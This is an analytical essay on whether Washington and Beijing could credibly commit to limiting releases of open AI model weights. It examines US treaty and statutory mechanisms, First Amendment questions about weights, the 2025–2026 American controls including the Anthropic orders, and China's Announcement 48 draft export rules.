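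The penalty could become much larger if the released model later did serious harm. Respondents in the study by Levy and colleagues judged the broken promise without knowing whether the war went well or badly. If hackers used an American model to shut down hospitals, the opposition could say that the president had promised to keep such models private and then allowed this one's release. Even voters who had never heard of weights would understand that accusation. Chinese censors could suppress a similar accusation against Xi, at least for a while. In both countries, however, the harm might come years after the release, when the leader who allowed it had left office. A leader who expects that has little reason to consider the penalty when a company asks to publish.

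## American law as a guarantee

Law might still stop a leader from breaking a promise, even if voters are unlikely to punish him for it. In the model, the government could allow a release whenever the gain was large enough. An American president can't always do that, because he needs Congress to change a statute, companies can take his officials to court, and agencies normally publish a rule before anyone has to obey it. Several political scientists have argued that these limits make American promises more believable abroad, and the argument should hold for rivals as well as allies.

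### Law that binds and law that outsiders can read

A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change policy. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis showed that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move apart. Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly the law limits weight releases, with 0 meaning no limit. The president wants a 2, the House of Representatives a 5 and the Senate an 8, and the law stands at 4. The law stays there because the two chambers refuse to loosen it and the president refuses to tighten it. Any other law between 2 and 8 would be stuck too. The House adds nothing to this protection, because its preference lies between the other two.

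If an election then moves the president to 1, the House to 2 and the Senate to 3, all three want a looser law than 4 and can agree on one. A foreign government that counted only the bodies that must consent to a change would overrate the protection when one party controls them all. The same need for consent makes it hard to pass a limit where none exists. If the president doesn't want one, Congress can't create it unless it can override his veto.

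Peter Cowhey applied similar reasoning to foreign commitments in "Domestic Institutions and the Credibility of International Commitments" (1993), which compared the United States with Japan. He argued that the division of powers made it hard for Washington to abandon its postwar commitments, and that the openness of American politics let other governments follow policy as it developed. Japan's politics gave outsiders much less information. Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) argues for involving legislatures early. Legislators who take part reveal their objections before the deal is final, and those who have consented are more likely to pass the laws that carry it out. Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) also credits orderly succession, since a new American government normally inherits the old one's commitments.

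These arguments claim both that American law binds the government and that foreigners can read it. A rule can have either quality without the other. Foreigners can read a published regulation, but they shouldn't rely on it if one official can cancel it next week. A confidential order might bind a company completely without Beijing knowing about it. Beijing would want a release promise to have both qualities, with a limit that the president couldn't lift alone and a text that its own lawyers could compare with what American companies publish.

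### Four kinds of American promise

An American promise to China could take four forms, which differ in who must consent to it and who can later end it.

| Form | Who must consent | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | In practice, the president alone |
| Congressional–executive agreement | The president and a majority of each house | The president can usually withdraw, but only Congress can repeal the statute behind it |
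| Executive agreement | The president, using powers he already has | The president or any successor |
| Non-binding pledge | The president or an official acting for him | The president or any successor, without breaking international law |

A treaty is less secure than the two-thirds vote suggests. The Constitution describes how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. When Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, and in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power to end a treaty. Presidents have continued to withdraw from treaties on their own. Congress can try to prevent this. In 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or a new statute, but no court has tested that law. Congress can also pass a statute that contradicts an earlier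 treaty, and American courts will then apply the statute even though the country is in breach of the treaty under international law.

A congressional–executive agreement puts more of the promise into ordinary law. Both houses approve it, usually in a statute that also changes domestic law as needed. If a later president withdrew, the statute would remain in force until Congress repealed it, so developers would still need permission to publish. Repeal could be difficult because opponents in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

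A president can make an executive agreement in weeks. Federal law requires the State Department to report such agreements to Congress and publish most of them, and since 2023 it has also covered important non-binding arrangements, so even the weakest kinds of promise may be easy to read. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 and the understanding on military decisions that followed in November look like non-binding pledges, the form Barack Obama also used for the Iran nuclear deal. In Martin's terms, a president who chooses this form when a stronger one is available gives the other side some reason to doubt his support at home. But the Senate is so divided that he may choose it because nothing stronger could pass, in which case the other side can learn little about his intentions from the choice.

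### The rule that would bind developers

None of these forms would by itself stop an American company from releasing model weights. A treaty would almost certainly need a domestic rule to carry it out, and the strength of the American promise would depend mostly on that rule.

The strongest rule would be a statute requiring a licence to publish weights above the threshold, which a company could get only by showing that its model was safe. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and compare it with federal permits for aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. They argue that Congress would have to pass new legislation, because under the major questions doctrine courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. An agency that relied on an old law to require licences would risk losing in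 court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also concludes that the Court's rulings leave Washington little room to regulate open-weight models. Mark and Scher add that administrative procedure may be too slow for the technology. If a threshold took two years to revise, it could end up restricting models that everyone already had.

Export controls would be much faster. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send listed technology abroad or share it with a foreign national inside the United States. But the department's regulations exclude most published unclassified technology and software, and posting a file on a public website counts as publishing it. A company might therefore need a licence to send a powerful model's weights to one laboratory in Shenzhen, but not to post them online where every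 laboratory in China can download them.

Commerce could narrow the exclusion. It already controls some published encryption software and published files that a 3D printer can turn directly into gun parts. It could quickly add model weights above a threshold, because the 2018 act exempts export controls from the usual requirement to invite public comment and from most ordinary court review of agency decisions. But the next secretary could remove them just as quickly. Congress wrote the act to give the executive freedom in security matters, so Beijing would be relying on a power with few of the restrictions that Cowhey and Martin had in mind.

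Officials can also pressure companies without any rule. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* reports that the White House persuaded OpenAI to let it approve the first customers for GPT-5.6 one by one. Such pressure leaves no text that a foreigner could read or a court could apply.

### Are weights speech?

Even if Washington wrote a rule and meant to keep it, a developer could ask a judge to strike it down under the First Amendment, which forbids laws abridging the freedom of speech. If the judge agreed, the United States would break its promise involuntarily.

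The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission, and he sued. Rozenshtein (2024) reviews the rulings in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A district court ruled for Bernstein, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did the same. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It expressly left open whether object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs, deserves the same protection.

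The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, but regulators loosened the encryption rules before the court could decide. *Bernstein* therefore has no legal force, though judges still cite it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected as speech because programmers exchange ideas through it, but added that what the code can do matters when judges weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. Courts can therefore accept that code is speech and still restrict it, as the court did in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) when it upheld an order against distributing a program for unlocking DVDs.

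Rozenshtein thinks that weights fall outside this protection. People write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's analogy that handing over a padlock isn't speech, even though taking one apart may be the best way to learn how it works. Mark and Scher agree that weights resemble object code, but they expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. A developer that lost the right to publish its weights could therefore still publish the paper explaining how it made them.

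An essay in Lawfare disagrees, arguing that language models are themselves models of expressive activity and have a strong claim to count as pure speech, in which case a restriction would have to survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in First Amendment law. Even Rozenshtein allows exceptions. People might have a right to use a model, as they have a right to play a video game whose machine code nobody reads, and a rule that cut them off from the weights could violate it. Publishing weights might also count as speech if a developer did it to protest AI regulation. The government could still win that case if its interest was important and unrelated to suppressing opinion, and if the rule restricted speech no more than necessary.

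The Supreme Court has not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI model weights. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* reports that in the 2024 *NetChoice* decision on social media, almost every justice doubted whether the use of AI tools counted as protected speech in that setting. In January 2025, the Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok after assuming that the First Amendment applied. Both decisions suggest that Washington would have a fair chance of defending restrictions on weight releases in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless.

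Those protections would affect what Washington could promise. Judges are most hostile to a prior restraint, an official ban on something before it is published. Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban, which the government can defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable danger, from a licensing scheme, which courts may accept if the procedure is fair. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, the licensing body must decide quickly, bear the burden of proving that the material is unprotected and submit to prompt review by a judge. An agreement that let American officials hold a model for a year while they consulted Beijing would probably not meet these requirements.

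A threshold based on the number of parameters would be the easiest for Beijing to check, but one based on capability would be easier to defend in an American court. A judge who asks whether a parameter limit restricts more than it needs to will notice that a large model can be harmless and a small one dangerous.

Requiring companies to disclose information is legally much safer for the government than stopping them from publishing. In March 2026 a federal judge found that a California law requiring developers to summarize their training data probably didn't violate the First Amendment (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). He treated the summaries as commercial information that helps customers choose between models. Washington could therefore promise more confidently to make its developers report on their models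 than to make them withhold the weights.

A developer could get around the licence requirement without winning its case. If a judge suspended the requirement for even a day during the case, the company could publish the weights, and a later ruling for the government couldn't recover them. A judge might refuse to suspend the rule for that reason. But even a fast court order can come too late. The State Department fought for years to stop a company called Defense Distributed from posting its designs for printable guns, then settled the case in 2018 and let it go ahead. The company posted the files on 27 July. A judge in Seattle blocked the release four days later, but people had already downloaded them. The settlement also shows how a government that had lost interest in a promise could use a lawsuit to escape it, by defending the rule badly or agreeing to give it up.

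The following numbers are invented to illustrate the risk. If there is an 80 per cent chance that a developer sues during the life of the agreement, and a 25 per cent chance that a judge then suspends the rule, the overall chance of suspension is 20 per cent. In the earlier example of a loss that recurs for ever, Beijing needed 80 per cent confidence that Washington would comply. The risk from a lawsuit would already equal all the doubt Beijing could accept, so Beijing would have to be certain that the president would never change his mind.

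### Weight controls in 2025 and 2026

Washington's own attempts to control powerful models give some idea of how well its law binds and how easily foreigners can read it.

In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published the first American export control on model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in China's draft rules. The text gave the threshold, the countries it favoured and the department's reasons, and anyone in Beijing could read it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. But the rule exempted published weights, as well as the weights of closed models weaker than the best open one. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would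 not enforce it.

The rule was easy to read, but it lasted less than four months. A new administration could drop it without a court ruling or a vote in Congress, because an agency had made it under executive powers. The rule was also Washington's only formal control on weights, and it did not cover the releases that a promise to China would have to stop, which suggests that stopping them was not a priority.

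The next control was less public. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, recounts that on 12 June 2026 the department reportedly ordered Anthropic to keep the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had released them three days earlier. It couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes the order as an unpublished letter. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register.

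The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July. *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the order a prior restraint and complained that officials had not told the public what threat they saw or which law they were using.

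The episode gives Beijing reasons both to believe and to doubt an American promise. It shows that Washington can stop a leading company within a day, which makes it harder to blame a later release on lack of power, but also that Washington can change its mind in under three weeks without asking anyone. The order concerned models that people used through Anthropic's servers, which the company could turn off. If Anthropic had already posted the weights, the order would have achieved very little.

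The measure closest to a release rule was Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, issued ten days before the order of 12 June. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would submit their most advanced models for government evaluation. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* cited people familiar with a closed meeting on 4 August, at which White House officials told American companies that the testing would not apply to open-weight models. The article added that the framework might stay private.

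Tech Brew suggests one reason for the exemption is that reviewing an open model's safeguards would achieve little, since anyone can download the model and strip them out. This is a sensible objection to testing, but it is an equally good reason to decide before publication whether to publish a model at all. The administration hasn't drawn that conclusion. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told a security conference that open models have a "tremendous role" and that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours.

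American openness still helped in these cases. Bloomberg printed the June letter, and companies told reporters what officials had said in private, so Chinese diplomats could probably learn the main points of both measures. But a leak shows them what the policy was on one day, and doesn't let them compare a later decision with an agreed text, as Lipson's and Cowhey's arguments about openness require.

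### Whom the courts protect

While it was fighting over exports, Anthropic was also suing the government over a different matter. It had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Harris and Cho follow the two lawsuits that Anthropic filed on 9 March.

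A federal judge in California suspended one of the designations on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the government's purchasing agency put Claude back on its lists. On 27 August she struck down that designation permanently, along with an order to military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic, finding violations of free speech, due process and administrative law. The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September, which lets the Defense Department keep Anthropic's products out of its systems. Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California* reports that the court had earlier refused to suspend that designation, deferring to military decisions during the conflict with Iran.

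The California ruling supports the idea that courts hold American officials to the law, even when the president has taken a personal interest. The D.C. ruling shows that judges defer more readily to the government on national security. A limit on weight releases would also raise security questions, so the government could hope for similar deference if it wanted to enforce the limit.

Yet both cases began when the government acted against a company and the company sued. If Washington broke a promise to restrain releases, it would be allowing a release that the developer wanted, so the developer would have no reason to sue. Beijing could protest to the State Department, but it couldn't expect an American judge to enforce the agreement. A rival developer or a safety group would first have to show that the release had injured it in particular. It would then face *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), in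 which the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. The export-control statute also excludes most of the ordinary grounds for suing the agency.

American courts are therefore much better at freeing a developer from a restriction than at making the government impose one. Under a tariff agreement, this bias would often help the foreign partner, because an importer who has to pay an unlawful tariff can sue to remove it. Under a promise to hold back releases, the people who want to publish have the best access to the courts. Congress could partly correct this with a statute that requires the government to refuse certain licences and lets competitors sue, though a competitor would still need to prove its injury, probably after the weights were public.

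### Party divisions and the 2026 elections

Kenneth Schultz argued in "Perils of Polarization for U.S. Foreign Policy" (2017) that as the parties have moved apart, presidents find it harder to win the other party's votes for treaties, and policy swings more sharply when the White House changes hands. Both trends weaken long-term promises, because the first pushes presidents towards agreements they can make alone and the second makes a successor more likely to cancel them. Schultz was questioning older work on American credibility, which assumed that a new president would mostly keep the last one's commitments.

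In a survey experiment in Britain that Rachel Myrick published in 2022, people prompted to think about American polarisation took a worse view of the relationship between the two countries. Her book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025) argues that extreme partisanship erodes the advantages that democracies have claimed in foreign affairs, including steady policy and reliable promises. The British experiment involved the public of a close ally, so it can't show how Chinese officials would judge an American promise. They have less goodwill to lose, and may already assume that any agreement will end with the president who signed it. In the model, that assumption means the agreement has a low chance of survival, which weakens both governments' promises.

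AI divides the parties less neatly than some other subjects. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned in the midterms on worries about jobs, electricity bills and children's safety. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. By WilmerHale's count, they had won 256 House seats to 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races still open.

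The new majorities add a veto player whose preferences differ from the president's, which ought to make American law more stable, but that law contains no limit on releases. To pass one over opposition in the Senate, the 55 Democrats would need five more votes. To override a veto, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. A treaty also needs 67 votes if every senator votes, so even if all 44 Republicans supported a release treaty that Trump had signed, he would need 23 other senators. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out that the administration keeps the instruments it had before, including the executive order on testing. Trump could still make an executive agreement with Xi and later abandon it.

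Congress will have more effect on what outsiders can learn. Its committees can demand documents, call officials to testify and subpoena those who refuse, and Jones Walker expects them to examine the unpublished system for reviewing models before release. A hearing could put that system on the public record, which the administration has avoided doing. It would also show Beijing whether senators in both parties supported a limit, a better indication than the president's signature of whether the promise would last beyond 2028.

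It is unclear whether Congress would want such a limit. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes Democrats as agreed that AI needs guardrails but divided over licensing. Maria Cantwell, in line to chair the Senate committee that handles most technology bills, has proposed enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. By 2 December, however, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The Standard's editorial *Tech backlash and diplomacy* reports that the incoming committee chairs intend to tighten controls on China's access to advanced chips, but suggests that Congress could use its control of spending to push the White House towards talks on AI safety.

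The most likely way around a veto is to attach the measure to a bill the president can't easily refuse, such as the annual defence authorization, which National Law Review names as a possible vehicle for AI legislation. A release limit passed that way would also bind developers under the next president, who would need Congress to repeal it but could still tell the responsible agency to approve every application.

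## Beijing's freedom to act and to reverse itself

Xi Jinping faces few of the obstacles that would slow a release limit in Washington. He needs no votes from an opposition party, and no Chinese judge is likely to suspend a rule that he supports. If he promised Trump that Chinese developers would not publish weights above a threshold, his ministries could order them to stop the same day. The ministries could withdraw the order just as fast, so Washington would have to decide how far to rely on the promise.

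### The unbound ruler's problem

Douglass North and Barry Weingast described the problem in "Constitutions and Commitment" (1989), a study of the English crown's borrowing. The seventeenth-century Stuart kings forced rich subjects to lend to them, repaid late or not at all, and dismissed judges who opposed them. The king's power made it harder for him to borrow, because lenders knew that nobody could make him repay. After the revolution of 1688, he could no longer raise taxes or change the terms of a loan without Parliament. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate fell from 14 per cent in the 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

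They argue that a ruler can earn trust either by repeatedly keeping his word or by accepting rules he can't change alone. They put more weight on the rules, because a king who is losing a war will sacrifice his reputation with lenders to survive.

Later historians have questioned parts of this story. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British interest rates stayed high and unstable for decades after 1688 and moved largely with wars. David Stasavage argued in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) that a parliament protected lenders only when lenders and their allies had enough power inside it. If he is right, a believable promise on weights would require a body that can say no to Xi and has somebody in it who wants the weights kept private.

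### Can an autocrat bind himself?

China is an awkward case for North and Weingast because, after 1978, investors put enormous sums into a country whose rulers could have taken their property at any time. Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer offer an explanation in "Investment without Democracy" (2011). They argue that a ruling party can protect its members from the leader if it gives them ways to learn what he is doing and to act together. He then can't seize one member's business without risking a response from the rest, so members invest, and he gains from the growth. They illustrate the argument with the Chinese Communist Party.

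The protection covers only the people the party organises. The founders of Chinese AI companies may be among them, but the American government isn't. A strong party could therefore help a developer that wants to release its weights, much as American courts would, without helping a foreign government that wants to stop the release.

Written law might also restrain a ruler who could ignore it. In *Constitutions in Authoritarian Regimes* (2014), Tom Ginsburg and Alberto Simpser explain that a constitution in such a regime can serve as an operating manual for officials, a billboard announcing the regime's intentions, a blueprint for the society it wants, or window dressing. Even an unchallenged ruler has some reason not to change an operating manual, because officials and companies have arranged their work around it and sudden changes would confuse them. China's technology export catalogue, which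 lists the technologies whose export the state prohibits or licenses, works this way. But removing an item from the catalogue causes little confusion, because companies that needed a licence to export it can then do so without one.

A leader who expects to stay in office long has a more personal reason to keep his word, since he will still be there when the other side responds. Mancur Olson argued more generally in "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993) that a secure autocrat looks after the economy he expects to keep taxing, while one who may soon fall takes what he can. Xi has led the party since 2012 and could still be in office long after Trump leaves in January 2029.

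In the model, whose numbers are invented, a year of cooperation is worth 2 and a release is worth 10. A leader who cares only about his own time in office, and fears no penalty at home, would gain more by keeping the promise only if he expected at least eight more years of cooperation. Two years, roughly what Trump has left, would be worth only 3.4. Xi is 73, so he would have to expect to rule until at least 81. He has named no successor, and the next leader might not feel bound by a promise that depended on Xi's personal standing.

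### Swings in technology regulation

Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024), a study of how Beijing regulates its technology companies, provides a way to test these replies. She describes a cycle. While the leadership appears to favour growth, regulators leave a young industry alone and its problems build up. Once the problems alarm the leaders, officials compete to show zeal and go too far. When this hurts investment and jobs, the leadership signals that regulation should ease, and the officials back off.

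In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. The following April the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, under a law in force since 2008 that officials had hardly used against internet platforms. In July 2021 the cyberspace regulator opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after its shares began trading in New York. By 2022 the economy was weak, and leaders were promising to support the same industry. In February 2025 Xi invited Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

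Ma belonged to the Communist Party, but that did not save Ant's share sale. The competition law was the same in 2021 as in 2019, so a foreigner could not have predicted the fine by studying it. Xi was in charge throughout, so having one leader for years did not keep policy steady. In Washington, by contrast, one president's rule on weights disappeared when another took over, though Trump's order to Anthropic shows that a single administration can also reverse itself within weeks.

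Beijing had not promised any foreign government to leave Alibaba alone, and Xi may treat a promise to an American president with more care than a domestic regulation. But the same kind of officials would have to carry it out. If growth disappoints in 2028 and Xi tells his ministries to support the AI industry, a licensing official could take that as a reason to approve releases near the threshold. Xi might learn of them only after the weights were public. China could therefore break the promise without Xi choosing to do so or any company defying him.

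### From the Manus order to the October draft

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has used the export catalogue before to gain a say over a particular deal. In 2020 it added algorithms to the catalogue after Trump's first administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission for a sale it was already negotiating.

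Beijing used different powers in the case of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, then led to its reversal. A Reuters story in The Standard puts the price at more than $2 billion. Beijing took some time to act, but Meta learned only after signing that the move to Singapore had not put Manus beyond China's reach. The order shows that Beijing has considerable power over a foreign buyer, and it gave other buyers little idea of the limits of that power.

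Beijing's public message in July 2026 was about openness. 世界新聞網's *中國AI戰略 3關鍵字布局全球* reports that Xi attended the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month for the first time. He called on countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source and sharing, alongside the demand for security and controllability that Webster quotes. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Shortly before the conference, China helped found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which already had 29 members.

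Those members complicate any promise Beijing makes to Washington. MOFCOM said in its October draft export rules that technology exports needed for cooperation among them would receive extra help. If Xi later agreed with Trump to hold back the best Chinese models, he might disappoint governments he had offered technology. In the model, this raises Beijing's temptation to allow a release, because publishing the weights would bring goodwill in those countries as well as customers.

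The press also reported in July that Chinese officials were consulting companies about new controls. Reuters could not immediately verify one such report, and neither MOFCOM nor companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu answered its questions straight away. In October MOFCOM confirmed, in answers to reporters reprinted by the Chinese news site ITHome, that it had heard the main companies' views before publishing the draft. Those companies therefore had a chance to influence the rules while foreign governments had only unconfirmed reports.

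Xi's speech alone did not make clear which way policy would go. He supported open source, which was consistent with leaving developers alone, but he also demanded control, which was consistent with banning releases. The draft that followed contained elements of both approaches.

### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited public comments until 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal count six AI technologies whose export the draft would prohibit and 17 that would require an export licence.

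The prohibited group includes AI tools for writing malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, and certain large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. The licensed group includes the weights of powerful general models, checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs and methods for making training more efficient. A licence would be needed if the model met any one of the draft's three tests, for compute, size (two trillion parameters) or "world-leading" ability. By October, the size test was the only one that any Chinese model had clearly met.

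ChinaTalk explains that "world-leading" means ranked in the global top ten by mainstream testing organisations or large industry platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and they often differ. A small model ranked ninth in one test of training efficiency might need a licence even if forty others were better overall.

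The ranking applies at the time of export, according to *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) by the American law firm Akin. If a model were covered only because of its ranking, its developer could wait until competitors had pushed it out of the top ten and then export it without a licence. Washington and Chinese companies would both struggle to predict which models the rule would cover. The size test is clearer, though the law firm Han Kun has asked how officials would count parameters in models that use only some of them for each task.

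The draft would also require a licence for any model trained on "important data", a broader category than core data, whatever the model's size. Jincheng Tongda & Neal report an exception where such data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent and the developer meets further conditions. Another exception covers data that is lawfully public. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Washington normally could not check how MOFCOM had applied the rule to a particular model.

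Even so, foreigners can read much more of China's draft than they could of Trump's unpublished June order to Anthropic. MOFCOM published its proposed technical limits, took comments and answered questions about its reasons. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Cowhey's argument about American openness.

### The duty to register

One part of Announcement 48 took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters of any of the 40 technologies must first register the export with MOFCOM, even if they began it before 16 October. The duty covers:

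- transfers of ownership abroad, such as the sale of intellectual property;
- permission for someone abroad to use technology held in China;
- changes that make a foreign entity the owner or actual controller of technology in China;
- other cases in which MOFCOM expressly requires registration, by notice or other means.

ChinaTalk reads the provision on changes of ownership as turning the Manus decision into a general rule, which a future buyer can find in the text. But under the provision for other cases, MOFCOM can add to the duty at any time, and the wording does not require it to publish the notice. A company might therefore receive instructions that no foreign government had seen.

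Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registration is meant to find out what companies are exporting and to guard against risks, and that it does not place a technology on the restricted list. Registration is not a licence, and exporters judge for themselves whether they have to register. It is unclear whether a developer must do so before posting weights for anyone to download. Open licences seem to fit the wording of the rule, because they give people abroad permission to use the model. The registration form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But Akin wrote on 20 November that it was still unsettled which activities companies must register.

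MOFCOM's spokesperson described the revision as a regular part of managing technology trade, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Changes to the catalogue are common, but ChinaTalk found no earlier revision in which Beijing had attached a registration duty to a draft. This time Beijing imposed one without any notice period, while giving the public a month to comment on the permanent rules.

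### Why the draft would not stop a release

Announcement 48 excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. MOFCOM also plans simplified procedures, including automatic licences, for the open-sourcing of restricted AI technology. It expects companies in these cases to be able to export almost as soon as they report. The effect is easiest to see by following a developer with a new model of 2.5 trillion parameters:

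1. Before publication the weights are a restricted technology, so the developer needs a licence.
2. Because it intends to publish them openly, it can use the simplified procedure and receive a licence automatically.
3. Once the weights are public, the controls no longer apply to them.

As drafted, the rule would give Beijing advance notice of the release but would probably not prevent it. MOFCOM could turn it into a release limit with a small change, either by removing open-sourcing from the cases that qualify for automatic licences or by holding an application for review. Congress would have to pass a new statute to give Washington an equally secure power to refuse. But MOFCOM could restore the automatic licence just as easily, and Akin notes that MOFCOM has not released all the details of how the simplified procedures would work.

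The licensing system would also make it harder for Chinese officials to claim surprise at a release above an agreed threshold if the developer had applied for permission. They could still say that the company had never applied, and Washington would have no access to the licensing file to check.

Beijing has commercial reasons to keep some weights at home. Under the draft, companies could still sell access to restricted models through apps and APIs without an export licence, but installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the leadership prefers to keep research and intellectual property in China and sell access abroad, and that the market was already moving that way. If he is right, Chinese companies would give up less by withholding their strongest weights than their history of open releases suggests,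 and would have less reason to press Xi to break a promise to withhold them. The automatic licences for open-sourcing suggest that Beijing had not yet given up the influence that free models bring.

### A draft in early December

Beijing does not appear to have adopted the revised catalogue by early December 2026. Two days after comments closed, Jincheng Tongda & Neal treated the registration duty as binding and the rest as a proposal. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note, did the same. It is dated 3 December, though the firm may have written it earlier. A source told Reuters that China was expected to adopt the rules by the end of the year and issue guidance later.

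The final version could differ a good deal from the draft. In April 2023 China's cyberspace regulator published draft rules that would have required generative AI services to keep their output true and accurate. The version it issued that July asked them only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted models that companies didn't offer to the Chinese public. In December 2023 another regulator proposed limits on spending in online games. Tencent and NetEase, China's largest game companies, lost tens of billions of dollars in market value, and a month later the draft was gone from the regulator's website.

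Washington might get no warning of the final thresholds. Announcement 28 of July 2025, the previous revision of the catalogue, took effect on the day it was published. MOFCOM says it will adjust the list "dynamically" and promptly remove technologies that are no longer advanced. A trade ministry has little reason to guard obsolete technology, but it could drop a model from the list while that model could still help someone build biological weapons.

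MOFCOM can legally refuse a licence, but it may not control every developer. Officials may not hear of a doubtful case unless the company reports it, and ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could design a model to fall just below two trillion parameters. Chinese companies already upload weights to Hugging Face, an American hosting site that China's internet filter has blocked since 2023, so an engineer who can get around the filter could do the same without permission. Fear of punishment probably makes companies as prominent as Alibaba comply. It may have less effect on an employee who is leaving the country, or on a small laboratory that doesn't know an obscure ranking has put its model in the top ten.

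### Lifting a rule and releasing a model

Beijing's ability to reverse itself matters more for model weights than for most exports. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) could lift a restriction one day and restore it the next, but any weights developers published in between would stay public.

A brief suspension would weaken a limit on weight releases more than a limit on mineral exports. If Beijing enforces a mineral export limit for 51 weeks of the year and suspends it for one, foreign buyers get about a week's supply, perhaps somewhat more if they stockpile, and the limit keeps most of its effect. Under a release limit, developers may have spent those 51 weeks finishing models that they weren't allowed to publish. If the rule lapses for a week, they can post all of them, and the limit will only have delayed their release.

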